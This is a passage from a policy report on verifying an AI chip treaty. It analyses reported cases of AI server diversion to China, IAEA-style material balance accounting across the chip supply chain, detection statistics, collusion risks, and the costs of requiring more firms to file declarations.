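The largest case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 and presented itself as the end user. Many of the servers went from an American assembly site to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer and on to China. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April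 and mid-May 2025.

The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the Taiwan manager remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

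Supermicro's returns would have named the buyer and listed the accelerators in each server. The returns for the April and May shipments would have been due by the end of June 2025, months before the Commerce Department first inspected the buyer's warehouse in December. They would have shown one company receiving servers at an extraordinary rate, but not the onward shipment to China, because the buyer arranged that.

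As the orders increased, the company's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The co-founder and the Taiwan manager allegedly worked to get the holds removed. The manager also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. A declaration would have helped in this case mainly by showing the figures to someone the sales managers could not overrule.

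A serial number on a server's case does not prove what is inside it. Supermicro's auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that they were looking at non-working copies. Commerce Department inspectors were allegedly shown non-working copies too in December.

Inspectors would have to switch on a random sample of servers, read the identifiers from the GPUs and compare them with the assembler's list. The sample need not be large. If a tenth of the servers were copies, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one.

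#### The Taiwan case

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over exports of Supermicro servers with Nvidia chips. Eight face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of a Supermicro distributor.

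Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. If each server had eight B300 GPUs, as the standard models do, the 74 have the computing power of about 1,360 H100s and could reach the draft treaty's training limit in under nine days.

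Supermicro would have listed the servers in its return by the end of the month after they left its site. If they went to the distributor, the return would have listed a company that sells servers and has no obvious need to run 130 of them, so inspectors could have asked who the final customer was. For the 16 servers that went directly to China, comparing the return with Taiwanese export papers might have identified the customer sooner. But several of the accused worked for companies whose statements the verifying body would have relied on, so the return could have listed a false end user.

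#### The EarthMade case

A smaller case shows the problem of resale. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a Los Angeles-area technology company for allegedly smuggling servers to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, identifies the company as EarthMade Computer, a reseller. The company allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million and went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

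The assembler, which prosecutors have not named, would probably have reported an ordinary domestic sale to a California address about a month after it happened. Only EarthMade could have reported the next shipment, or that two Malaysian shipping companies paid it more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

Even without a report from the reseller, inspectors would have had a reason to ask EarthMade where the 27 servers were if the assembler had reported them and no American data centre had registered them. Resellers should therefore at least have to report transfers, even if they don't count as manufacturers.

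The order also gives a rough idea of the scale of the Supermicro case, which the public documents describe mainly in dollars. $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers at EarthMade's average price of about $281,000, or 14,500 accelerators if each server had eight. The real number could be lower because some of the diverted servers may have contained newer, more expensive GPUs.

#### Brokers and loose GPUs

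Several other US cases involve GPUs that defendants bought or sought without servers, as far as the official statements show. Nvidia sells some GPUs as plug-in cards, which customers can fit into ordinary servers. A server assembler's return would not include a card that never entered its factory. The card's manufacturer could report its serial number and the distributor that received it, but would rarely know who bought it after that.

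The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner and the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces charges against four people in a Florida case over GPU exports. According to EconoTimes, the declared buyer in that case was a property company that had never completed a property deal. A seller's return would have revealed this unusual customer within weeks if someone had checked its line of business.

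Small brokers can evade export controls for years. An affidavit in the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* alleges that a trading company in El Monte, California, exported GPUs and other technology to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. The assembler's records would have helped trace the GPUs only if each reseller had added its own records.

In another case, from March 2026, the defendants allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. A return that lists only shipments would omit orders the seller refused. Adding a short line for suspicious orders would capture them and help other assemblers' inspectors watch for the same buyer, who might try elsewhere.

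The November 2026 BIS rule tightened control of some of these routes by extending the licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to EconoTimes. The EarthMade servers started with a sale to an American reseller, a kind of sale the change does not affect.

### Repairs, rebuilt servers and cloud companies' own designs

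Even when the operator is honest, a data centre's hardware soon differs from the list that came with its servers. If 3 percent of the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU data centre failed each year, technicians would replace 3,000 GPUs a year. On the GB300's boards, the GPUs are soldered in place beside the CPU, so technicians typically replace the whole board, which sends a working GPU to the repair centre along with the failed one.

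This stream of parts could plausibly hide diversion. An operator could report working boards as failed, send them away and receive new ones. The repair centre would have to report the identifier of every accelerator it received, sent out or scrapped, and inspectors would need to test some of the boards reported as failed. Spare boards in storage would also have to be declared.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit salvaging or reselling components from broken AI hardware unless the technical body authorises it. Repair centres routinely reuse good parts, so they would need a standing authorisation and a record of each accelerator they return to service. A complete ban on reuse would be simpler to check but would lead to the destruction of many working GPUs.

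A buyer can also move a server's boards to a different chassis. The original server's serial number then no longer identifies the GPUs, though each GPU keeps its own identifier. The agreement should therefore count accelerators and use the server's serial number only to record their location. Moving an accelerator to another server in the same registered data centre could simply be recorded as a correction to the register.

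Several large cloud companies design their own accelerators, boards and racks, as Google does for its TPUs and Amazon for its Trainium chips. No server brand is involved in the transaction, and there may never be an invoice for a complete server. A contract manufacturer usually still does the assembly, so a duty based on custody would cover it. If a cloud company does the last stage of assembly in its own building, that building becomes an assembly site and the cloud company has to file.

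When Quanta builds a rack for a cloud company, Quanta reports the shipment and the cloud company reports its arrival, so each report can be checked against an independent one. If the cloud company builds the rack itself, it makes both reports, and the last record from an outside supplier would be the board maker's shipment to the cloud company.

### Joining the register of installed chips

Assemblers' returns list the accelerators that left a factory and their destination, while the draft treaty's chip register lists the accelerators at a data centre. The two records would contain the same identifiers, and so could be matched, if the agreement required electronic identifiers. The draft calls for serial or other unique identifiers only "where available", and the annex would have to narrow that phrase for new chips.

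Scher and colleagues would require the technical body to approve every transfer and would allow inspectors to watch. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states would agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. The assembler could supply the list of accelerators for that approval, which would create a provisional entry in the register. The data centre would confirm the entry after reading the identifiers from the machines.

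Timing is the main difficulty. Suppose a server leaves an assembler on 1 April and the receiving state last updated its register on 31 March. On the old US timetable, the assembler's return is due by 31 May, and the receiving state's next 90-day update is due at the end of June. If the server never arrived, the verifying body might not find out until almost three months after it left. The 74 servers in the Taiwan case could have reached the training limit in less than nine days. Confirmation within a few days of delivery would be much more useful than frequent returns from the factory.

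Data centres often receive racks before they have enough power to run them, and a rack may wait in a warehouse for months. Checks that locate a running chip can't help during that time. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations. It offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. Physical inspections could cover the gap, but Avellar considers them too costly to be routine and recommends them for high-risk exports. Inspectors would know from the assembler's list which warehouse to visit and which accelerators should be there.

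Some new hardware would never enter the register. The draft requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. A GB300 tray equals about nine H100s, well below the first limit, and has 1,152 gigabytes of memory, just below the second. A buyer could have 18 trays, which hold a full rack's worth of GPUs, delivered to 18 addresses without any of them being registered.

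The draft forbids owners from combining or rotating such small stocks to avoid monitoring, and asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Assemblers' returns would help states do this, because the 18 deliveries would share a buyer, a payer or a carrier. The returns would therefore have to include single trays and boards as well as complete racks.

Accelerators already in use when the agreement begins would have no such return, so inspectors would have to rely on the register, physical counts and the old sales records that Scher and colleagues propose to collect. Each year's production would enter the register with an assembler's record, so the share without one would shrink as new chips were added and older ones wore out.

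## What the extra records would reveal when compared

Substrate makers, test firms and server assemblers can each count what they received and what they sent on. A verifying body could compare those counts with a packaging plant's declaration, much as nuclear inspectors compare records of uranium and plutonium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the tools nuclear inspectors use and attributes the inspection system's success largely to this kind of cross-checking. As an AI equivalent, Krawec describes a private inventory report listing all the hardware in a data centre, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no organisation has the power to demand one.

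### Accounting for each handover

The basic tool is the material balance. For any site and period:

unexplained difference = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + scrap + closing stock)

The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the same equation and calls the result "material unaccounted for". A positive result means goods are missing. If the result is negative, the site has more than its records explain, which at a packaging plant could point to undeclared purchases.

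One stage's shipments are the next stage's receipts, so the balances form a chain. The table shows a year's production at an imaginary packaging plant whose accelerators all go into 72-GPU racks. All the figures are invented, and each row counts one substrate or package per accelerator.

| Stage | Opening stock | Received | Scrap, failures and spares | Closing stock | Sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
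| Substrates at the packager | 60,000 | 1,070,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1,030,000 packages started |
| Packaging line | 50,000 | 1,030,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 packages sent to test |
| Final test | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 950,000 good packages |
| Board assembly | 40,000 | 950,000 | 5,000 | 49,000 | 936,000 packages on boards |
| Rack assembly | 60,000 | 936,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 936,000 packages in 13,000 racks |

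The packager received 134,000 more substrates than there were accelerators in the finished racks, although nobody diverted anything. Scrap, failures and spares explain 97,000 of the gap, and larger inventories explain the other 37,000.

A manager who wanted to hide packages could inflate any of these terms. If the plant reported 50,000 scrapped packages instead of 30,000, and 980,000 finished ones instead of a million, its balance would still close with 20,000 working accelerators missing. The IAEA calls unverified discards and corrections "MUF tuners" when an operator can use them to adjust a balance this way. A chip agreement could require plants to keep scrapped packages until inspectors had counted them and tested a sample.

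Stocks can be large. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025. It also estimates that US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025. Without a closing-stock term, either stock would look like an enormous diversion.

Inspectors can check a stock by examining a sample. The IAEA calculates the sample size as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If a warehouse declares 50,000 packages and 1,000 are dummies, inspectors would need to check 150 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They would have to read each chip's number electronically, as with the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

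#### Delay

Goods in transit are in neither company's stock, so the receiver's total for a period should equal the sender's total, plus the goods in transit at the start, minus those in transit at the end.

Production time causes a bigger mismatch. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so two-thirds of the packaging work for one quarter's sales falls in the quarter before. When output is growing quickly, packaging and sales figures for the same quarter can therefore differ widely. Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI. That implies about 485,000 in the second quarter. Under the packaging assumption, packagers would have started about 695,000 TPUs in the second quarter, 210,000 more than Broadcom shipped.

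A yearly balance would reduce this error but would also delay finding a real loss. Once each package has a number, inspectors can compare records package by package, which is better than comparing them month by month. The IAEA already pairs individual shipments of nuclear material with their receipts, which it calls transit matching. It sends states the results twice a year, which would be too slow for accelerators.

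### How large a difference should count

The IAEA treats countable items differently from bulk material. If a site holds only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigation. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, inspectors expect some difference because no measurement is exact. They estimate its standard error, the typical size of the difference that measurement errors alone would cause, and check whether the actual difference is more than two or three standard errors from zero.

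The agency's standard for this error is 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plutonium fuel factory, 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 percent at a separate waste store.

Inspectors can count numbered accelerators and substrates, but the number of working packages a plant makes from those substrates is uncertain because some packages fail. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield for TSMC's CoWoS-S process at 95 to 99 percent. If inspectors knew only that range, the 1,030,000 started packages listed in the table could have produced anywhere from 978,500 to 1,019,700 good ones. If every yield in the range were equally likely, the standard error would be about 12,000 packages. A separate error of 9,000 in the stock and scrap figures would raise it to 15,000, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of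 their squares. Some packages fail before the plant mounts them on a substrate, so good plant records could reduce the error.

In a large industry, a small percentage error can hide a large amount. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a 1990 calculation for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a 1 percent measurement error and one stocktaking a year, inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss only if it exceeded 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

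The 246 kilograms is calculated as 3.29 × relative error × throughput. The 3.29 reflects two choices, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss. An advisory group gave the IAEA its first numerical goals of this kind in 1977, as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A chip agreement could choose different rates, and the IAEA now gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate.

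### An illustrative plant with two outside records

The same formula shows how much two outside records would add at the imaginary plant, which declares 1,000,000 packages a year. Inspectors predict its output once from substrate records, with a standard error of 15,000, and once from test records, with a standard error of 5,000. Both standard errors are assumed for illustration.

If the plant is honest and the errors follow a normal distribution, the prediction will exceed the declaration by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5 percent of the time, so inspectors set the alarm at that level. A diversion must be another 1.645 standard errors above it to trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. The smallest diversion they can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 standard errors.

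| Record used | Standard error | Alarm level | Smallest reliably detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | 15,000 | 24,675 | 49,350 |
| Tests | 5,000 | 8,225 | 16,450 |
| Both, with independent errors | 4,743 | 7,803 | 15,606 |

The last row takes a weighted average of the two predictions. The best weights are proportional to the inverse square of each standard error, which gives 90 percent to the test records and 10 percent to the substrate records. The combined error σ follows from 1/σ² = 1/15,000² + 1/5,000². Adding the substrate records lowers the detectable diversion by only 5 percent, from 16,450 to 15,606.

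A plant that hides packages would probably keep them away from the outside test firm. The test records would then match the false declaration, and only the substrate records would show a difference. The calculation above leaves out this case because it assumes that hidden packages appear in both records, which is why it makes substrate makers seem hardly worth including.

The weighted average would be a poor choice in that case because it gives the substrate records a weight of only a tenth. The plant would have to hide about 156,000 packages before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing, compared with 49,350 if they used the substrate records alone.

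Inspectors should therefore run the two comparisons separately. If they allowed each a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, the total would stay at or below 5 percent. The smallest detectable diversion would rise to about 54,000 packages for substrates and 18,000 for tests. This slight loss of sensitivity is acceptable because running both comparisons covers both ways of hiding output.

#### Why totals are not enough

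Even 15,606 missing packages, if they were as fast as Nvidia's B200, would equal about 36,000 H100s and could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about eight hours. If inspectors had only the test totals, 1,000 missing packages would have about a 7 percent chance of raising an alarm, barely more than the 5 percent chance of an alarm when none are missing.

Matching identifiers is far more sensitive than comparing totals for finding packages that disappear after a test firm has recorded their numbers. Inspectors can look for each number in the next company's receipts, and a single missing package is enough to justify a question. But they can't search for a number that no outside firm recorded, so totals are the main paper check on hidden production.

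A plant could also hide packages gradually. If it hid 8,000 a year, inspectors using test totals would have about a 48 percent chance of an alarm after one year. After four years, the missing packages would total 32,000, but the standard error would only double to 10,000 because random errors partly cancel out. The chance of an alarm would then be 94 percent. Comparing totals over several years helps only if the errors vary from year to year. If inspectors used the same wrong scrap rate every year, the error would grow as fast as the diversion.

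### Shared data and collusion

A second record adds less when it relies on the same source as the first. Suppose the packager tests some packages itself and tells the verifying body how many, and also supplies the yield that inspectors use to predict its output from substrate shipments. If both figures are wrong in the same direction, both predictions of its output will be too.

Order data can cause the same problem. A packager may send the same sales forecast to its substrate maker and its test firm. If either company reports what the packager ordered instead of what it shipped or received itself, its return partly repeats the packager's forecast. Declarants should therefore report figures from their own stock and shipping records.

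The 5 percent gain from combining the records in the example disappears if their errors are modestly correlated. Correlation is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. At a correlation of one-third (5,000 ÷ 15,000), the substrate records add nothing to the weighted average. At a higher correlation, inspectors could in theory use the substrate records to correct the error that both sets share, but they would have to know the correlation accurately.

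Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many accelerators smugglers brought into China through 2025. One method starts with reports of accelerators leaving legitimate supply chains and gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other starts with sellers in China and gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two medians are close, but several of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between wholly separate sources.

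#### Companies that agree on a false account

Nuclear inspectors have long had to consider collusion between sites. One trick the IAEA describes is "borrowing", in which one site lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The agency counters this by inspecting both sites at almost the same time, or by arriving at short notice on random dates. Inspectors could catch borrowed accelerators more easily if they recorded the fuse numbers, because the same numbers would appear at both sites.

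False records are harder to detect when they match. If one government orders a packager and a test firm to leave out the same packages, the test records won't reveal the omission, however low their standard error. But an unrelated substrate maker in another country may still have a full record of the substrates it sold.

| Packages left out | Chance of an alarm from the colluding test firm | Chance of an alarm from the foreign substrate maker |
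|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 5% | Almost 100% |

The 5 percent in the middle column is the false-alarm rate, so those alarms would be unrelated to the missing packages. With a test firm outside the government's control, the chance of an alarm at 10,000 packages would rise to 64 percent. A verifying body should therefore find out who could force a company to lie before it assesses how precise the company's figures are.

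A foreign supplier's records can also fail to reveal undeclared packages. The state could stockpile substrates before the agreement begins, then use them for packages it never declares. Inspectors would need to count the opening stock at every packaging plant to prevent this. The state could also buy substrates through a trading company or from a domestic maker under its control. In either case, the foreign maker's sales to the declared packager would look normal.

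### Which violations each tier could expose

The next table applies these limits to the four violations. "Early" means before the accelerator is complete, and "late" means after it has left the packaging plant. Each entry assumes the outer firm reports honestly.

| Violation | Substrate makers | Separate interposer makers | Test firms | Board and server assemblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared output at a declared site | Early, if the excess is large | Early, if the packager buys interposers | Late, if the packages go to an outside test firm | Late, if the packages reach a declared assembler |
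| Undeclared packaging line | Early, if it buys from a declarant | Early, if it buys from a declarant | Missed, if the line tests its own packages | Late, if the packages reach a declared assembler |
| Diversion between packaging and installation | Missed | Missed | Late, but only up to the next handover | Late, at a stock count or when the data centre reports no delivery |
| Separate hidden supply chain | Missed, unless it buys from a declarant | Missed, unless it buys from a declarant | Missed | Missed |

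Records from substrate makers and server assemblers complement each other best. A hidden packaging line can't finish any packages without substrates, so a suspicious order could alert inspectors about two months before the accelerators are ready, going by Epoch AI's eight-week estimate. Once the packages leave the plant, inspectors need the assembler's records to track them.

Records from separate interposer makers would mostly repeat what inspectors could learn from substrate makers. They are most useful when the packager's substrates come from its own country and its interposers from another. The table omits film makers because film totals would miss all four violations, and film makers' customer lists could expose a hidden packaging line only if they first revealed an undeclared substrate plant.

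Detecting diversion takes two records, one from the sender and one from the recipient. A test firm can report that it shipped 10,000 packages to a board maker, but its declaration will look the same whether or not they arrived. Test firms' declarations would therefore be much less useful if board makers stayed outside the agreement.

#### From a difference to an explanation

A difference that sets off an alarm still needs an explanation, and nuclear inspectors have sometimes waited years for one. Lyman describes a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, where the unexplained difference had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed that powder had stuck to the equipment, but resisted the inspectors' request to cut the equipment open and measure it. After the dispute became public, the operator spent $100 million recovering the powder and replacing the equipment, which took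 until late 1996.

Accelerators don't stick to the insides of machines, so most disputes should be simpler. A packager might still refuse to let inspectors examine failed packages, or claim that the missing packages were in a customer's warehouse. The agreement would need to set a deadline for answering inspectors' questions and give them the right to visit the places named in the answers.

A more encouraging example comes from Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, where a broken pipe leaked about 83 cubic metres of liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety instruments were faulty. The first warning came from the nuclear material accounting staff, who noticed, eight months after the leak began, that the plant had measured less material than its suppliers' figures implied. Comparing records can reveal losses that instruments miss, but it has to be done often enough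 to find them early.

### What outside researchers can already infer

Public information about the industry is already fairly good, and declarations would add to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) use.

Epoch AI's method resembles a material balance done without access to the factories. It starts with each designer's sales, adjusts them for inventory and delay, and works out how many components the accelerators needed. To estimate the number of packaging wafers, it divides the number of accelerators by the number of packages that fit on a wafer and by the packaging yield. It then compares the result with an estimate of total supply.

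The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of how many three-nanometre wafers TSMC shipped is much larger than in the example. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from these wafers by an assumed price of $20,000 each. Its figures for the four quarters of 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. If inspectors had a standard error of 5 percent for the imaginary plant, they could reliably detect only diversions of more than 164,500 packages. Declared wafer counts would avoid the need to guess prices.

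These estimates also show that a count is more informative for CoWoS packaging than for advanced logic wafers. The four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI page lists the shares as over 90 percent and about 12 percent. Most advanced logic wafers go into phones and other products, so an error of 1 percent in the total logic count would equal about a tenth of the wafers used for accelerators.

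This public account contains little information about substrates. Epoch AI includes them in a cost category called "auxiliary", with power delivery and other parts. Part-by-part reports from substrate makers would therefore give inspectors a count of substrates, which these estimates lack.

#### Chips with an owner on paper

Epoch AI's ownership figures look more complete than those for components, as they trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and about 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these and leave around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

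For each of Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI estimates the company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and assigns it roughly the same share of the chips. Microsoft, for example, gets about 21 percent for 2025. "Trace" is a strong word for this method, since it does not follow individual chips. It also assumes that none of the chips assigned to these customers went to China secretly. If someone had stolen 5,000 accelerators from one of these companies, the 15.7 million would still include those chips. The upper limit of a million is therefore less certain than it looks.

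The ownership figures also leave out unsold stock, which for Nvidia was worth about $21 billion at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, sales count from the date the chip company delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the final owner. Assemblers' declarations would show which accelerators were still in their factories and which had left.

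Honest mistakes can be as large as the diversions inspectors hope to find. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an estimate that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The double count had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent, which is more than the group's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. If each chip had an identifier, a simple search for duplicates would catch this kind of mistake.

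Estimates of smuggling are even rougher. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI had to guess what share of diversion is discovered to make its own estimate, and used a median of about 25 percent.

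The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes closest to the comparison a verifying body would make. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of servers at Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. These may have been in storage or at sites missing from the catalogue, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. With assemblers' returns, inspectors would have the serial numbers of the missing GPUs and could ask Megaspeed to show them each one.

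## What more declarants would cost

Covering the outer firms would roughly quadruple the number of declared sites, even if the agreement limited the duty to AI-related work. Without that limit, the number could rise more than twentyfold. The extra paperwork would be a fairly small burden in either case. Resolving mismatched records, protecting trade secrets and persuading more governments to admit inspectors would be a larger one.

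### How many firms and sites each group adds

No public list covers all of these sites, so the ranges below are rough estimates. The columns for AI-related work include only sites that make parts for accelerators or handle the accelerators themselves. The columns for the whole trade have no threshold and include every package substrate plant, chip test plant and factory that makes servers or their boards.

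| Group | Firms, AI-related work | Sites, AI-related work | Firms, whole trade | Sites, whole trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate and film makers | 8–14 | 15–30 | 30–50 | 60–120 |
| Separate interposer makers | 3–8 | 3–10 | 5–15 | 10–25 |
| Test firms | 8–15 | 15–35 | 100–150 | 300–500 |
| Board and server assemblers | 20–35 | 50–100 | 100–300 | 300–1,000 |
| All outer firms | 39–72 | 83–175 | 235–515 | 670–1,645 |

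For comparison, there are perhaps 30 to 50 core sites. That estimate starts from Scher and Thiergart's count of fewer than twenty fabs for cutting-edge AI chips and adds memory lines and advanced packaging plants.

The substrate figures are the most reliable. Ten companies make large ABF substrates or are entering that business, and Ajinomoto and Sekisui make the film. For test firms, the BIS list of 24 approved OSATs is a starting point, but it omits KYEC and the Chinese companies, and many of the firms it lists do not test accelerators. The figure for the whole trade is much higher because chips for phones, cars and washing machines also need testing.

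The estimate for server assembly is the least certain, because its sites change quickly. It also accounts for more than half of the extra AI-related sites. The totals slightly overstate the increase, because ASE, Amkor and some others would already be filing for their packaging plants. But they leave out repair centres and resellers, which could outnumber all the other outer firms if each had to report transfers.

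These numbers are small compared with those in other reporting systems. The British authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with about 350 organisations a year to collect information on chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. That is several times the number of outer firms doing AI-related work worldwide.

The number of sites does not drive every cost equally.

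| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Preparing reports | Number of sites |
| Checking reports | Number of shipments between declarants |
| Resolving honest errors | Number of comparisons, and how often the records disagree |
| Inspecting sites | Number of visits, which depends on the budget and the rules |
| Protecting trade secrets | Number of firms, and how much of the supply chain one database covers |
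| Obtaining consent | Number of host states |

### Preparing reports and resolving honest errors

If each site files four returns a year and spends 40 hours on each, the 83 to 175 extra sites would spend between 13,000 and 28,000 hours a year, the work of about 7 to 16 full-time employees. The whole trade would need 60 to 146 employees. Companies would spend more in the first year, when they had to connect the returns to their factory software, and a small test firm with one relevant product would need much the same software as a large one. Even so, the expense would be minor for an industry that sells racks for $3 million each.

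Comparing the returns also takes little work when they agree, but the experience of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, suggests they often will not agree.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists: Schedule 1 for those with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 for those with some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 for those that industry makes in large quantities. In their declarations for 2023, states reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. According to OPCW (2025), the records of 567 of these transfers, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies. These involved 89 states, and the OPCW has to follow them up with their governments.

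Declarations matched far more often for Schedule 1 chemicals, with both the sending and the receiving state declaring 28 of that year's 29 transfers. There were few transfers, and the convention requires both states to notify the OPCW before each one. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, states add up a year's trade by weight, which leaves much more room for honest differences. Each accelerator has its own number, so accelerator records should agree more often than those for drums of chemicals, provided companies report each shipment and not just a total.

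The error rate matters more than the number of declarants. If 150 sites each traded with ten others, quarterly returns from the 750 trading pairs would produce 3,000 comparisons a year. At the chemical discrepancy rate of 70 percent, the verifying body would have to explain 2,100 mismatches. At 2 percent, it would have to explain 60, which a small team could handle. BIS avoided most of this work in its January 2025 rule by asking only a few foundries for quarterly reports.

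Late returns would cause further trouble. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted annual chemical declarations in 2024 met the deadline. If lateness were random, both ends of a transfer would be declared on time in only about 56 percent of cases (0.745²). There is little sign of improvement, as 66 states with something to declare filed on time for 2025, compared with 69 the year before (OPCW, 2026). An AI agreement could reduce the delay by having companies send returns directly to the verifying body and copy their government.

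Some errors also waste inspectors' time. In 2024, incorrect declarations sent three OPCW teams to plants that were not subject to inspection. Inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of that year's 200 industry inspections, and eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Most of the problems therefore seem to have been incomplete paperwork, and a body with several times as many declarants should expect more of it.

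### Spreading inspections over more sites

If one of N declared sites is in violation and inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance that they visit the violator is 20/N. With 30 sites the chance is 67 percent, with 150 it is 13 percent, and with 300 it is 6.7 percent. Inspectors would have to visit 200 of the 300 sites to restore the original 67 percent. If they instead drew 20 of the 300 at random each year, the chance of having visited the violator at least once after five years would still be only 29 percent.

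This is a serious objection to a long list of declarants, but it assumes that inspectors know nothing about the sites. They could give 15 of the 20 visits to the 30 core sites and the other five to the 270 outer ones. A violator among the core sites would then have a 50 percent chance of a visit, compared with 67 percent if there were no outer declarants. An outer site's chance would be only 1.9 percent, which may be acceptable for a substrate plant whose main role is to supply figures about other firms.

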